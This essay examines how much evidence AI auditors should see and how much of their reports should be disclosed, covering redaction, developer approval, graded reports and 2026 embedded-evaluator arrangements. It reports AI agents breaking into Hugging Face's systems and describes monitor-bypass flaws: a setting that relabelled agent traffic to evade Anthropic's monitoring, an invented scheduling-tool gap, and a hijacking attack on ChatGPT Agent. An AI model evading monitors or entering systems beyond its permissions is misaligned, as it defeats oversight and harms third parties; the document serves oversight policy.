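# How much detail AI audit reports disclose, how much evidence auditors see, and information security

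## What an AI audit report contains and who may read it

In an AI audit, outside auditors check whether a company that builds AI systems (the developer) meets stated expectations, such as a law, an industry standard or the company's own safety promises. The auditors gather evidence, reach conclusions and write a report. Part of the evidence is usually confidential, and so is part of the report. People in AI policy disagree about how much confidential material auditors should see and how much of the report everyone else should get. Both questions became practical in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, let outside researchers work inside their offices.

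### Audits, evaluations and system cards

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines an audit as an evaluation of performance against expected behaviour, and sorts audits by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a second-party audit, a customer or other contractual partner examines them, or hires someone to. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body examines them, usually under standards set beforehand.

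*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines "auditor" more narrowly than everyday usage does. The paper covers frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Its auditor is always a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information, who verifies the developer's safety and security claims and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Journalists and the organisations themselves also write "evaluator" or "assessor" for people who meet this definition.

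An audit report is easy to confuse with a system card or a model evaluation. A developer publishes a system card alongside a new model, often with test results. The card is the developer's own account even where it quotes outsiders, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that details of how developers reached those results are often scant. In a model evaluation, someone gives a model a set of questions or scenarios and analyses its responses. An audit may include many such tests, but it also covers the company around the model. It does so because many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, according to *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour.

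*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from March 2026 in which one researcher from the nonprofit METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). The monitoring covered only traffic that Anthropic's software labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. The researcher found that changing one software setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitors entirely, a flaw that questioning the model would not have exposed.

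### The parts of a report

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to open with which risks the auditor examined, which it left out, and why (for example, too little time or a refusal of access). The report should then give the assurance level, which is how much confidence the conclusions deserve given the evidence. Next, it should present the conclusions, with any reservations, and explain the reasoning for each in enough detail that another auditor with the same access could repeat the key steps. It should end with recommended fixes and, where confidentiality permits, documentation of the underlying evidence. Charnock and colleagues also want the report to include the methods, the questions the auditor could not resolve, and the contract terms that limited what the auditor could examine or publish.

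No binding standard requires any of this. Several evaluation organisations have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions that includes questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its release, but got only four. Under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Readers can give the evaluators' conclusions less weight only if they know how little time the evaluators had. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and calls this an essential part of their arrangement.

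### Evidence access and disclosure level

Every audit involves two choices that are easy to confuse. Evidence access is what the auditor may see, run, copy or ask about during the audit. Disclosure level is how much of the findings and evidence each group of readers receives afterwards.

Charnock and colleagues divide auditors' access into infrastructure (the models, code and monitoring systems), personnel (interviews, meetings and message channels) and documents. An auditor can have plenty of one and little of another. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a company statement offering them source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training), depending on what each evaluation needs. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment"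 doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports, however, that Apollo's terms let OpenAI withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risk or intellectual property. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages.

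Access can also differ within one audit team. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes a scheme in which generalist auditors read policies and governance records on ordinary company systems, while technical evaluators handle model weights and security forensics in a room with no outside network connection and no way to export data.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of disclosure to the general public. At the lowest, nobody outside learns that an audit took place. At the second, the public learns only that it took place, its purpose and its dates. They think this can mislead, since people may take a company's participation as a sign that its practices are adequate. At the third, a summary report gives the main findings and the auditors' access and limitations, so readers can judge roughly how far to trust the findings but cannot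 inspect the evidence. At the fourth, a detailed report lets readers follow the reasoning and separate the well-supported conclusions from the tentative ones. Other groups, such as a company's board or a regulator, may get a different level of disclosure from the public.

How much evidence auditors see and how much their reports disclose are separate choices, as two engagements in 2026 show. From July 21 to August 11, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI to examine its agent monitoring, with access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report. Under the agreed terms, the public received a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, by contrast, Anthropic, Google, Meta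 and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written-out reasoning, and supplied non-public information on how they use and monitor AI. METR published that report at length, and Charnock and colleagues note that it did not need the companies' approval to do so.

| | Little published | Much published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deep access | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August 2026: code, documents and staff inside, a broad summary outside | METR's Frontier Risk Report: internal models and non-public information from four developers, a long public report |
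| Shallow access | An outsider tests a model through its ordinary interface, and the developer mentions the result briefly in a system card | An outsider runs the same kind of test and publishes the full report on its own website |

Conclusions lower in the table rest on weaker grounds, while those further left are harder for anyone else to check. A report on a shallow test can therefore be published in full and still establish very little.

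### Reasons for withholding

Developers and auditors may want to withhold at least seven kinds of material from the auditor, the report's readers, or both.

- Trade secrets. The practice tasks on which a developer trains its models are valuable to a competitor, particularly in bulk.
- Model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model. No report would print them, but a report might well describe where a company stores them and who can open the store.
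- Unfixed vulnerabilities. Before Anthropic repaired its monitoring, a published account of the relabelling trick would have doubled as instructions.
- Hazardous knowledge about biology or cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers already hold back details of their biological and chemical threat models, that is, their accounts of how an attacker might use an AI system to do harm.
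- Test questions. Once a developer trains on them, even by accident, a high score on the same test no longer means much.
- Personal data. A company's message channels mix discussions of safety with employees' private information.
- Export-controlled information. The law may forbid foreign nationals to see certain technical material, so an auditor's nationality can decide which files that auditor may open.

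These reasons restrict different people and last for different lengths of time. Export controls can restrict the audit team before anyone considers publication. The auditor needs to keep test questions secret, above all from the developer. The case for withholding a vulnerability weakens once the developer has fixed it, whereas a method for making a pathogen stays dangerous.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed letting developers remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or commercially sensitive material from audit reports, along with information that third parties gave in confidence, but not findings that are simply unfavourable. A serious unfixed flaw is both unflattering and dangerous to publish, so a company that wants to hide one to avoid embarrassment will often have a valid security reason to remove it.

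Redaction removes specific passages from a report, whereas summarising produces a new, shorter text. A redaction can be marked with a black bar or a note, or it can be silent, so that the reader doesn't know anything is missing. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026), a paper on records of which AI model handled a user's request, recommends keeping a single record with marked redactions for each audience. The auditor would receive the fullest view and the reasons for each removal. In the July–August work at OpenAI, by contrast, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to The Straits Times.

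### One finding in four versions

This example and its numbers are invented. A developer states publicly that it monitors all the AI agents its staff use. The auditor examines ten days of logs containing 500,000 agent actions and finds that 190,000 (38%) never reached the monitor, because agents that staff start through one scheduling tool bypass it. The auditor then plants 20 harmful-looking actions on each route, and the monitor flags 17 on the monitored route and none on the unmonitored one. An email shows that engineers noticed the gap in March, but the developer has not closed it.

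The full report goes to the board and senior executives. It names the tool and the setting responsible, gives the counts and both tests, quotes the email, and recommends closing the gap within 30 days. It also states that the developer withheld one project's logs, so readers cannot determine what happened in that project, and the true share could be higher or lower than 38%. These readers can check the arithmetic, repeat the tests and order the repair, but they could also use the bypass.

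The regulator's copy omits the tool's name, the setting and the engineers' names, but keeps the 38% figure, the test results and the March date. From these, a regulator can conclude that the public claim was false and that staff had reason to know it, and can set a deadline. But the copy lacks the details needed to repeat the test, so the regulator must rely on the auditor or send an inspector to find out whether the repair works.

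The redacted report, for customers or outside researchers, contains this passage:

> Agents started through ████████ do not reach the monitor. They accounted for ███ of agent actions in the sample. Engineers had known about the gap since ██████.

Such a reader knows that the claim to monitor everything is false, but not whether the gap is 2% or 60% of activity, or whether the company had ignored it for a week or for half a year. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the auditor indicate whether redactions are material to the conclusions. These redactions plainly are, and a note saying so would at least warn the reader not to assume that the gap is small.

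The public summary might run as follows:

> The auditor examined the monitoring of internal AI agents. The monitor performed well on the activity it covers. The auditor recommended extending its coverage, and the developer has accepted the recommendation.

Every sentence in the text is defensible. A member of the public learns that an audit took place, what it was about, and that coverage could be wider. But the text gives them no basis to conclude that the developer's public claim was false, or that more than a third of agent activity went unwatched and still does. Most people would probably be reassured.

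Adding one sentence would fix most of the problem: "The monitor does not cover all internal agents, contrary to the developer's public statement." This would not show attackers how to get in or give competitors a method to copy. A report can therefore be short without being misleading, but whether it is depends heavily on who writes it and who can object. Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to boards and executives and less detailed versions to most others, and they want the auditor to attest that the public summary is fair.

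### Why the default matters

A disclosure default is what gets published or withheld unless someone gives a reason to do otherwise. The default matters even if anyone can request more, because readers may not know what is missing. A reader of the invented summary has no reason to ask about the 38%, since the summary gives no sign that the figure exists. A customer comparing two suppliers, or a journalist on a deadline, will usually work with the version they are given.

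Auditors know what is missing, but they may not have the leverage to insist on it. Brundage and colleagues point out that most third-party assessments are governed by individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". A small nonprofit that wants continued access will therefore probably accept whatever standard terms it is offered.

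Publishing by default also requires the developer to identify any passage it wants removed and give a reason, whereas withholding by default requires someone else to argue for releasing a passage that they may never have seen. For access to evidence, Charnock and colleagues favour openness by default. The developer would grant whatever the evaluator requests unless it had a specific reason to refuse, and it would tell the evaluator that reason.

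## The case for withholding by default and letting the developer approve publication

When withholding is the default, nothing from an audit becomes public until the developer agrees to release it. Companies have expressed support for this approach mostly through contracts and negotiating positions, but OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) applies a version of it to a related problem, flaws that OpenAI finds in other people's software. Under the policy's "Discreet by default" principle, OpenAI first tells the software's maker privately, and public disclosures "usually occur only after explicit vendor or open source maintainer consent". OpenAI is the examiner here, so it accepts much the same restraint that developers ask of their auditors, although it keeps the right to inform third parties, including the public, without consent in some circumstances.

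### Publication cannot be undone

A developer can publish a withheld passage later, but it can't fully retract a published one because people will have copied it. This gives anyone unsure whether a detail is dangerous a reason to withhold it, provided that someone reviews the decision later.

The developer should publish a passage now if the expected benefit exceeds the probability of misuse times the loss it would cause (B > p × L). Otherwise, it should withhold the passage and review it at a fixed date. B includes only what readers gain from having the passage now rather than at the review, since they can still get the rest later. L is the full loss from misuse, because withdrawing the passage after publication would not reduce it.

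In the invented audit from the previous section, agents started through one scheduling tool bypass the developer's monitor. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the full report, which names the tool, is worth $10 million to other developers because they can check their own systems for the same flaw. Each 60-day delay costs them $2 million of that value. If the report is published before the flaw is fixed, there is a 5% chance that someone exploits it and causes a $100 million loss. The cost of a 60-day delay (B) is then $2 million and the expected loss from publishing now (p × L) is $5 million, so the developer should hold the report and review it in 60 days.

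By the time of the review, engineers have repaired the flaw, and the auditor gives the repair a 90% chance of working. The probability of misuse therefore falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the expected loss falls to $500,000. Another 60 days of delay would still cost $2 million, so the developer should now publish. Withholding would still be better only if the repair had more than a 40% chance of failing.

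Publishing at once is worth $5 million ($10 million minus $5 million). Waiting 60 days and publishing after the repair is worth $7.5 million ($8 million minus $500,000). Never publishing is worth nothing. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to wait only if the wait ends. Without a firm review date, waiting becomes never publishing, the worst of the three plans. A developer that is slow to repair a flaw also keeps a valid reason for secrecy until the repair is done, so reviewers need to ask why the flaw is still open.

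For information that no repair makes safer, such as a method for making a pathogen, the answer may be "hold" at every review.

OpenAI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, followed roughly this order in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent to build an attack that worked about half the time. A successful attacker could control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The joint work took place in July, and OpenAI published its account on September 12. Readers learned how serious the attack was about two months late, which seems a minor drawback.

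### Auditors who work for several developers

METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which are competitors. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, is Anthropic's first choice as an embedded evaluator and may soon work inside competing developers too. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the arrangement is non-exclusive and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

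Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators will watch models during training and speak directly to employees. An evaluator with this access learns which training methods worked and, perhaps more usefully for a rival, which expensive ones failed. Even a hint in casual conversation, with no files stolen, could save a competitor months.

Reuters reported in October 2026, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. The companies and evaluators were discussing two safeguards. The developer's employees would observe embedded teams as they worked, and an evaluator embedded at one developer would be barred from working at another at the same time.

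Anthropic has also limited what its evaluators can see. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company withholds model architecture (the design of the network) from METR's embedded team because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architecture, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The embedded staff are also kept separate from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

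All of these measures restrict people or evidence rather than publication, which weakens this argument for letting the developer control publication. A developer's approval can keep a secret out of a report, but it can't stop an auditor from revealing the secret over lunch. Approval helps mainly when an auditor would publish a detail without realising its value to a competitor, and to prevent that, the developer needs a chance to read the draft and object.

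A developer that reads every draft in full may learn which tests the auditor ran, and could train its next model to pass them. *Position* (2025), a paper on outside evaluation of proprietary AI, argues that evaluation is effective only if both sides can protect their private information, and that current methods protect evaluators' information especially poorly.

### Access in exchange for control

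The third argument is that developers can offer less access if they fear what an auditor might publish. Most deep audits in 2026 were voluntary, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that leading AI executives signed that September, called for independent evaluation without specifying how to conduct it. On this view, a frank report that only the company reads is better than a public report by an auditor who saw nothing, because the frank report at least gets flaws fixed.

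In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, later investigated. They stood by their findings, but Reuters reports that they also said the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. If developers do respond this way, an auditor who insists on publishing everything may not be invited back.

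### What the companies promised and what they sought

In September 2026 both companies had promised auditors a good deal of freedom. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of outside evaluators. They would have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", in the words Reuters quotes. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) also reports the exception described earlier, which covers sensitive information but not merely unfavourable findings.

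OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". According to Reuters, OpenAI also thinks developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing and should disclose methods and conflicts of interest. Under its position, assessors should control their findings, while developers could protect sensitive information. Both promises thus contained an exception for sensitive material but left open who would decide what it covered.

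Anthropic announced its choice of Faculty on September 18. Faculty's work was to include attacking models to expose flaws, checking whether they behave as intended, and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for the work, although it thought funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The same day, more than 100 researchers called in an open letter for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

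Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications in talks as late as October 5, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. By October 8, one of them said, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have moved on. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information in its reports without the developer's consent. Technology companies usually impose such terms on the firms they work with, but those firms' job is not usually to tell the public whether their client is behaving safely.

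Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new firms, it said it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the reviewers learned how its models operate and built a working relationship with it. OpenAI replied that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

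Anthropic's reply confirms that it wanted approval rights in some cases. OpenAI's reply is harder to reconcile with that summer's pilot review by METR and Redwood, who could not independently disclose its redactions. However, Reuters reports that they expected more openness in future evaluations. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI accepted in November that it could not ask Apollo to redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

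Anthropic published its new terms on October 15, and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge |
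| Third (METR) | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Similar to the second tier |

Anthropic's tiers pair deeper access with broader publication rights. Its partnership with Faculty, which it had announced as embedded evaluation, was among those that still had more limited access and publication rights than METR's. This is the opposite of what should happen if evaluators had to accept more control over publication in exchange for deeper access.

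A defender of developer approval can argue that METR had earned its terms because Anthropic had already seen how it handles confidential material and bad news. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on non-public material from Anthropic, and still concludes that a section of the company's February 2026 risk report does not adequately support its claim that the risk is very low. On this reading, a reviewer needs approval only until it has earned the developer's trust, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its current review.

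Probation for new auditors is a much more modest proposal than requiring approval as a general rule, and it is easier to defend. But the developer alone decides when probation ends, so an auditor who wants it to end has a reason to soften its criticism. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators value their privileged access and "whether explicitly or implicitly, they know that it comes at a cost".

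The bargaining argument also depends on access staying voluntary. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes embedded evaluators as one of five elements of future legislation. If the law required access, developers would have much less to trade for control over publication.

### The developer as judge of its own secrets

One of the better arguments against developer approval draws on a concession by Amodei. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) points out that he wrote of Anthropic's own model cards and risk reports, which run to hundreds of pages, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He offered this as a reason to bring in outside evaluators, but if the developer approves what those evaluators publish, it is again choosing what to include and omit. Mother Jones makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's November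 agreements, arguing that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what is under investigation.

Even a sound rule, applied honestly, can give bad results when the party applying it doesn't receive the benefits of publication. In the worked comparison, the $10 million benefit goes to other developers. The audited developer gets none of it and may lose, say, $1 million in sales from the embarrassment whenever the report appears. If it counts only its own gains and losses, it should withhold the report at the first review and at every later one, even long after the repair has removed the danger.

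Supporters of developer approval usually reply that only the developer knows which details are still secret and what an attacker could combine them with. This is often true, and it's a good reason to let the developer flag passages. The terms between Anthropic and METR give Anthropic roughly that power. Clubic reports that Anthropic can demand cuts only within narrow categories fixed in advance, and that METR can say publicly that a cut is excessive without revealing what was cut. These limits answer much of the objection, but only by removing the developer's veto.

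### When the trade secret is the risk evidence

A person familiar with past dealings between developers and evaluators told Reuters that information relevant to a model's risk can overlap with what developers consider crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, Amodei wrote, as Infobae reports, that Anthropic had incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less serious, partly because of imperfect filtering of broken training environments. Those environments are practice tasks that developers guard as trade secrets, so an auditor who wanted to show what went wrong would have to describe some of the company's most valuable material.

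Defenders of withholding can reply that the auditor may state the cause without printing the tasks, as Amodei did. That is enough for a reader who trusts the auditor, but less useful to another expert who wants to know whether the filtering has improved or whether the same fault could produce something worse.

In the Hugging Face investigation, the overlap seems to have done limited damage. OpenAI redacted non-public information, and METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but they said the report omitted nothing else important to their conclusions. Their assurance may be less reliable because they also worried about deterring future invitations.

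### The cost of false reassurance

The comparison so far has counted only the harm that publication might do, but secrecy can also do harm. In the invented audit, the developer claims to monitor all its agents, and customers leave sensitive data with it partly because they believe the claim. Suppose this misplaced trust costs them $100,000 a day on average, or $6 million over 60 days.

The auditor could also publish part of the finding now, announcing that the monitoring has a gap, and name the tool 60 days later, after the repair. If the announcement adds a 1% chance that someone finds and exploits the gap before then, it adds $1 million to the expected loss.

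| Choice | Benefit to other developers | Expected loss from misuse | Cost of false reassurance | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish everything now | $10m | $5m | $0 | $5m |
| Hold everything for 60 days, then publish | $8m | $0.5m | $6m | $1.5m |
| Announce the gap now, name the tool after 60 days | $8m | $1.5m | $0 | $6.5m |

Once false reassurance is counted, withholding the whole report goes from the best of these three plans to the worst. Different numbers could reverse the order again. For example, saying nothing until the flaw is repaired might be right if the announcement alone could lead attackers to it.

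A defender might add that public alarm is also hard to undo. If an auditor misreads the logs and reports a gap that doesn't exist, the developer could lose customers who never see the correction. This is a fair reason to let the developer check the facts and attach a response before publication. It would justify a veto only if developers were more likely to block false findings than true and embarrassing ones.

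## The case for full evidence to auditors and graded reports to readers

A trusted auditor can examine material that the public should never see and then tell the public what it means. In financial auditing, for example, shareholders rely on the signed opinion of someone who has read the company's bank records. Brundage and colleagues apply this idea to AI in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Under their proposal, the auditor would see nearly everything and write one full report, and each group of readers would get as much detail as it needs.

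On this view, withholding evidence from the auditor does much more damage than withholding it from the public. Readers lose only the withheld file if the auditor has seen it, but if the auditor hasn't, every version of the report may be wrong and no reader can tell. For example, if most agents in the invented audit's withheld project bypassed the monitor, the 38% figure is too low in the board's copy, the regulator's copy and anything based on them.

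### What the auditor sees

At a minimum, Brundage and colleagues would let the auditor query the model with few limits on volume. For higher assurance (the paper distinguishes four levels), the auditor might also get the weights and internal activations, permission to modify the model, and a version without safety guardrails, to test how dangerous the model could be if the guardrails failed. The auditor would also read incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs, check how the company has used its computing power, and interview staff about anything the documents leave unclear.

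If a developer refuses one of these requests without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, which means counting the refusal against the company. The financial standards they cite are somewhat milder. They have an auditor who can't get enough evidence qualify the opinion or decline to give one, without assuming that the missing records were damning. Either response discourages refusal if it appears in the public summary, because most companies would rather not publish that the auditor could reach no conclusion about a project because the developer withheld its logs.

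Omissions are harder to handle than refusals, because an auditor can't ask for a file without knowing it exists. For the highest levels of assurance, the paper suggests sampling logs at random, comparing public documents with private ones, and giving employees protected channels and rewards for reporting what the company left out. An auditor could also add up the company's computing power and look for a large unexplained share, which might have been used for a model that nobody mentioned.

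The contract matters here too. Charnock and colleagues observe that an evaluator's needs are hard to predict at the start, but that granting new access too quickly may expose sensitive systems before they are adequately protected. They also warn that too much developer control over an evaluator's notes or records could undermine the evaluator's independence. For example, an auditor who had to leave all notes behind would struggle to defend a finding the developer disputed six months later.

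More access doesn't always produce better evidence. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) says that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they haven't told senior management. But staff who know that a reviewer will read their messages may censor themselves, or move sensitive conversations to channels that leave no record. This is a decent argument for grading the reports, because an engineer will probably speak more freely if only a few people can trace a remark to them.

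### Who receives which version

Brundage and colleagues divide the readers as follows.

| Readers | What they receive | What they can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators | The full report | Order repairs, and have another auditor with the same access repeat the key steps |
| Other employees and relevant government bodies | A lightly redacted version | Compare the findings with what they already know, and ask about the gaps |
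| Customers, investors and the general public | A standardised summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions, with the auditor's attestation that the summary is fair | Learn what the auditor examined and concluded, and how much confidence the conclusions deserve |

Employees may be the most useful readers of the middle version, because they know whether it describes their own team correctly and may notice if the auditor never visited another team.

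Before any version is final, the developer can correct factual errors, supply evidence the auditor missed and respond to preliminary conclusions. The auditor documents these responses and, where appropriate, includes them in the final record, so readers can see what the developer objected to and how the auditor dealt with it. Disputes over redactions go to arbitration or to a body that sets standards for the field, once one exists.

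Homewood and colleagues discuss a narrower kind of examination, in which an outside reviewer checks whether a company follows its own safety framework (its published rules for managing severe risks). Their four disclosure options range from disclosing nothing to publishing a detailed report, much like the four levels described earlier. They consider what each option would do for the company and for readers.

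Keeping a review secret protects the company's reputation, can make staff more cooperative, and hides the reviewers from hackers who might otherwise target them. But it gives outsiders no assurance. Disclosing only that a review took place gives the company some goodwill but puts little pressure on it to fix problems. The World Association of Nuclear Operators keeps its reviews of power plants confidential, although a plant may say that it has had one.

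A summary report puts more pressure on the company, but readers may suspect that the company picked the flattering parts. A detailed report gives the strongest incentive to comply and lets other companies learn from the findings. But readers may still wonder about the redactions, and internal approval could take a long time.

Homewood and colleagues then combine the choices about evidence and disclosure into three packages:

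| Package | Evidence the reviewer examines | What the public receives | What selected outsiders receive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimalist | High-level documents, such as organisation charts and board minutes | An acknowledgement that the review took place | Nothing further |
| More ambitious | Those documents, internal procedures and staff interviews | The overall result | A summary report |
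| Comprehensive | All of the above, plus day-to-day operations and technical systems | A summary report | A more complete version, under confidentiality agreements |

The selected outsiders are business customers, industry bodies and relevant government bodies. Even the comprehensive package doesn't give the public a detailed report. The minimalist package is nearly worthless to outsiders, because a reviewer who reads only organisation charts and minutes can't discover that 38% of agent activity is unmonitored. Even if the reviewer could, the public wouldn't hear about it.

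The two papers differ on who writes the summary, and this probably matters a lot. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the reviewer could write it, as often happens in finance, to reduce bias. Brundage and colleagues let the company publish a summary and have the auditor attest to it. Whoever writes the first draft decides what to mention, what to put first and how to describe it. An auditor who only attests has to object to particular sentences, and may accept several weak ones to get the worst one changed. Readers are better off if the auditor writes the summary and the company comments on it.

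### Disclosing the limits of the audit

A public summary has to tell readers what the auditor couldn't do. Such disclosure is a large part of AEF-1, the voluntary standard that members of the AI Evaluator Forum developed. According to Brundage and colleagues, the standard covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, limits on access and constraints on publication. It also requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

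Readers can easily overlook constraints on publication. If a report doesn't mention cyberattacks, the auditor may have found no problem, may not have looked, or may have agreed not to disclose its findings. A reader who knows the contract terms can rule out some of these explanations.

The biology evaluator SecureBio has published the practices it uses to meet and extend the standard. It states which configurations of a model it could test and for how long, and if its access was too limited to assess something important, it says so in the public report. Developers see the report before publication and can identify confidential business information for redaction. They can't use redaction to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings, and SecureBio tells readers whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

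SecureBio uses a separate test for hazardous biology. It checks material against an existing list of content that AI models should refuse to provide, consults people from universities, civil society and governments, or does both. This leaves the developer less room to decide for itself what is too dangerous to publish.

These rules govern what SecureBio writes, but they don't guarantee that its reports will be published. SecureBio still needs Anthropic's approval to publish, so if it refused to delete an unfavourable finding, Anthropic could withhold the whole report. The public would then receive nothing, and neither side would have broken SecureBio's rule against redacting bad news. The rule is much more useful when SecureBio also has a right to publish.

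ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government paper, goes further than the graded approach by recommending that evaluators maximise transparency by default and disclose enough for other evaluators to repeat the work where feasible. Under a graded scheme, the people able to repeat the work would mainly be those with the full report, so most outside experts would have to trust the auditor's findings.

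### Restricted and general reports on data security

Cloud companies have used graded reports for years. They hire an accounting firm to examine how they protect customers' data, and under the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the firm can write two kinds of report on the same criteria. A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report describes the company's systems and, in its fuller form, lists each control the auditor tested and the results, including any failures. It is for readers who know enough to interpret it, such as customers, business partners and regulators, and companies usually make them sign a confidentiality agreement first. A SOC 3 report gives the auditor's opinion without the detailed tests and results, and anyone may read it.

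Suppose an auditor checks whether a company closed the accounts of 40 former employees on time and finds that it missed three. The auditor might still conclude that the company's controls work well overall. Someone reading the SOC 2 report sees the three failures and can ask about them, while someone reading the SOC 3 report sees a favourable opinion and probably assumes there were no failures.

This precedent shows that two versions of one examination can coexist, and that companies will share a fairly detailed report when customers insist. AI developers already work this way to some extent. Homewood and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI share some security information under confidentiality agreements.

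The arrangement suits cloud security partly because those at risk are often customers who can demand the detailed report. A bank is harmed if its cloud company is careless with its records, so it has a reason to ask for the SOC 2 report and may switch companies if the report is bad. But a cyberattack by an AI agent could also harm people who have never bought anything from the developer. They can't threaten to take their business elsewhere, and no one will offer them the detailed report under a confidentiality agreement. In practice, a regulator or another public body has to read it on their behalf.

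SOC auditors also start from agreed criteria, so a favourable opinion means roughly the same thing at two companies. Brundage and colleagues say frontier AI has no universally accepted criteria detailed enough for this. Two AI auditors might both report "adequate safeguards" in short summaries and mean quite different things. Until the field agrees on criteria, a public summary needs to be longer than a SOC 3 report, because it has to explain what the auditor counted as adequate.

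### Twelve months to fix the problem

The United States keeps some criticisms of audit firms secret if the firms fix the problems in time. After accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US markets. The board publishes the flaws it finds in individual audits, without naming the audited companies. It can publish its criticisms of a firm's quality control, such as how the firm trains and supervises its staff, only if the firm fails to address them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the inspection report.

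The deadline is the best part of this rule because the firm can prevent publication only by doing the work. The firm also doesn't decide whether the work is good enough.

The other features transfer less well. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI companies may update their systems far more often than firms in other regulated industries update their products, so twelve months is a very long time in AI. If the developer in the invented audit took the full twelve months to close the gap, false reassurance would cost its customers $36.5 million (at $100,000 a day), more than seven times the $5 million expected loss from publishing everything at once.

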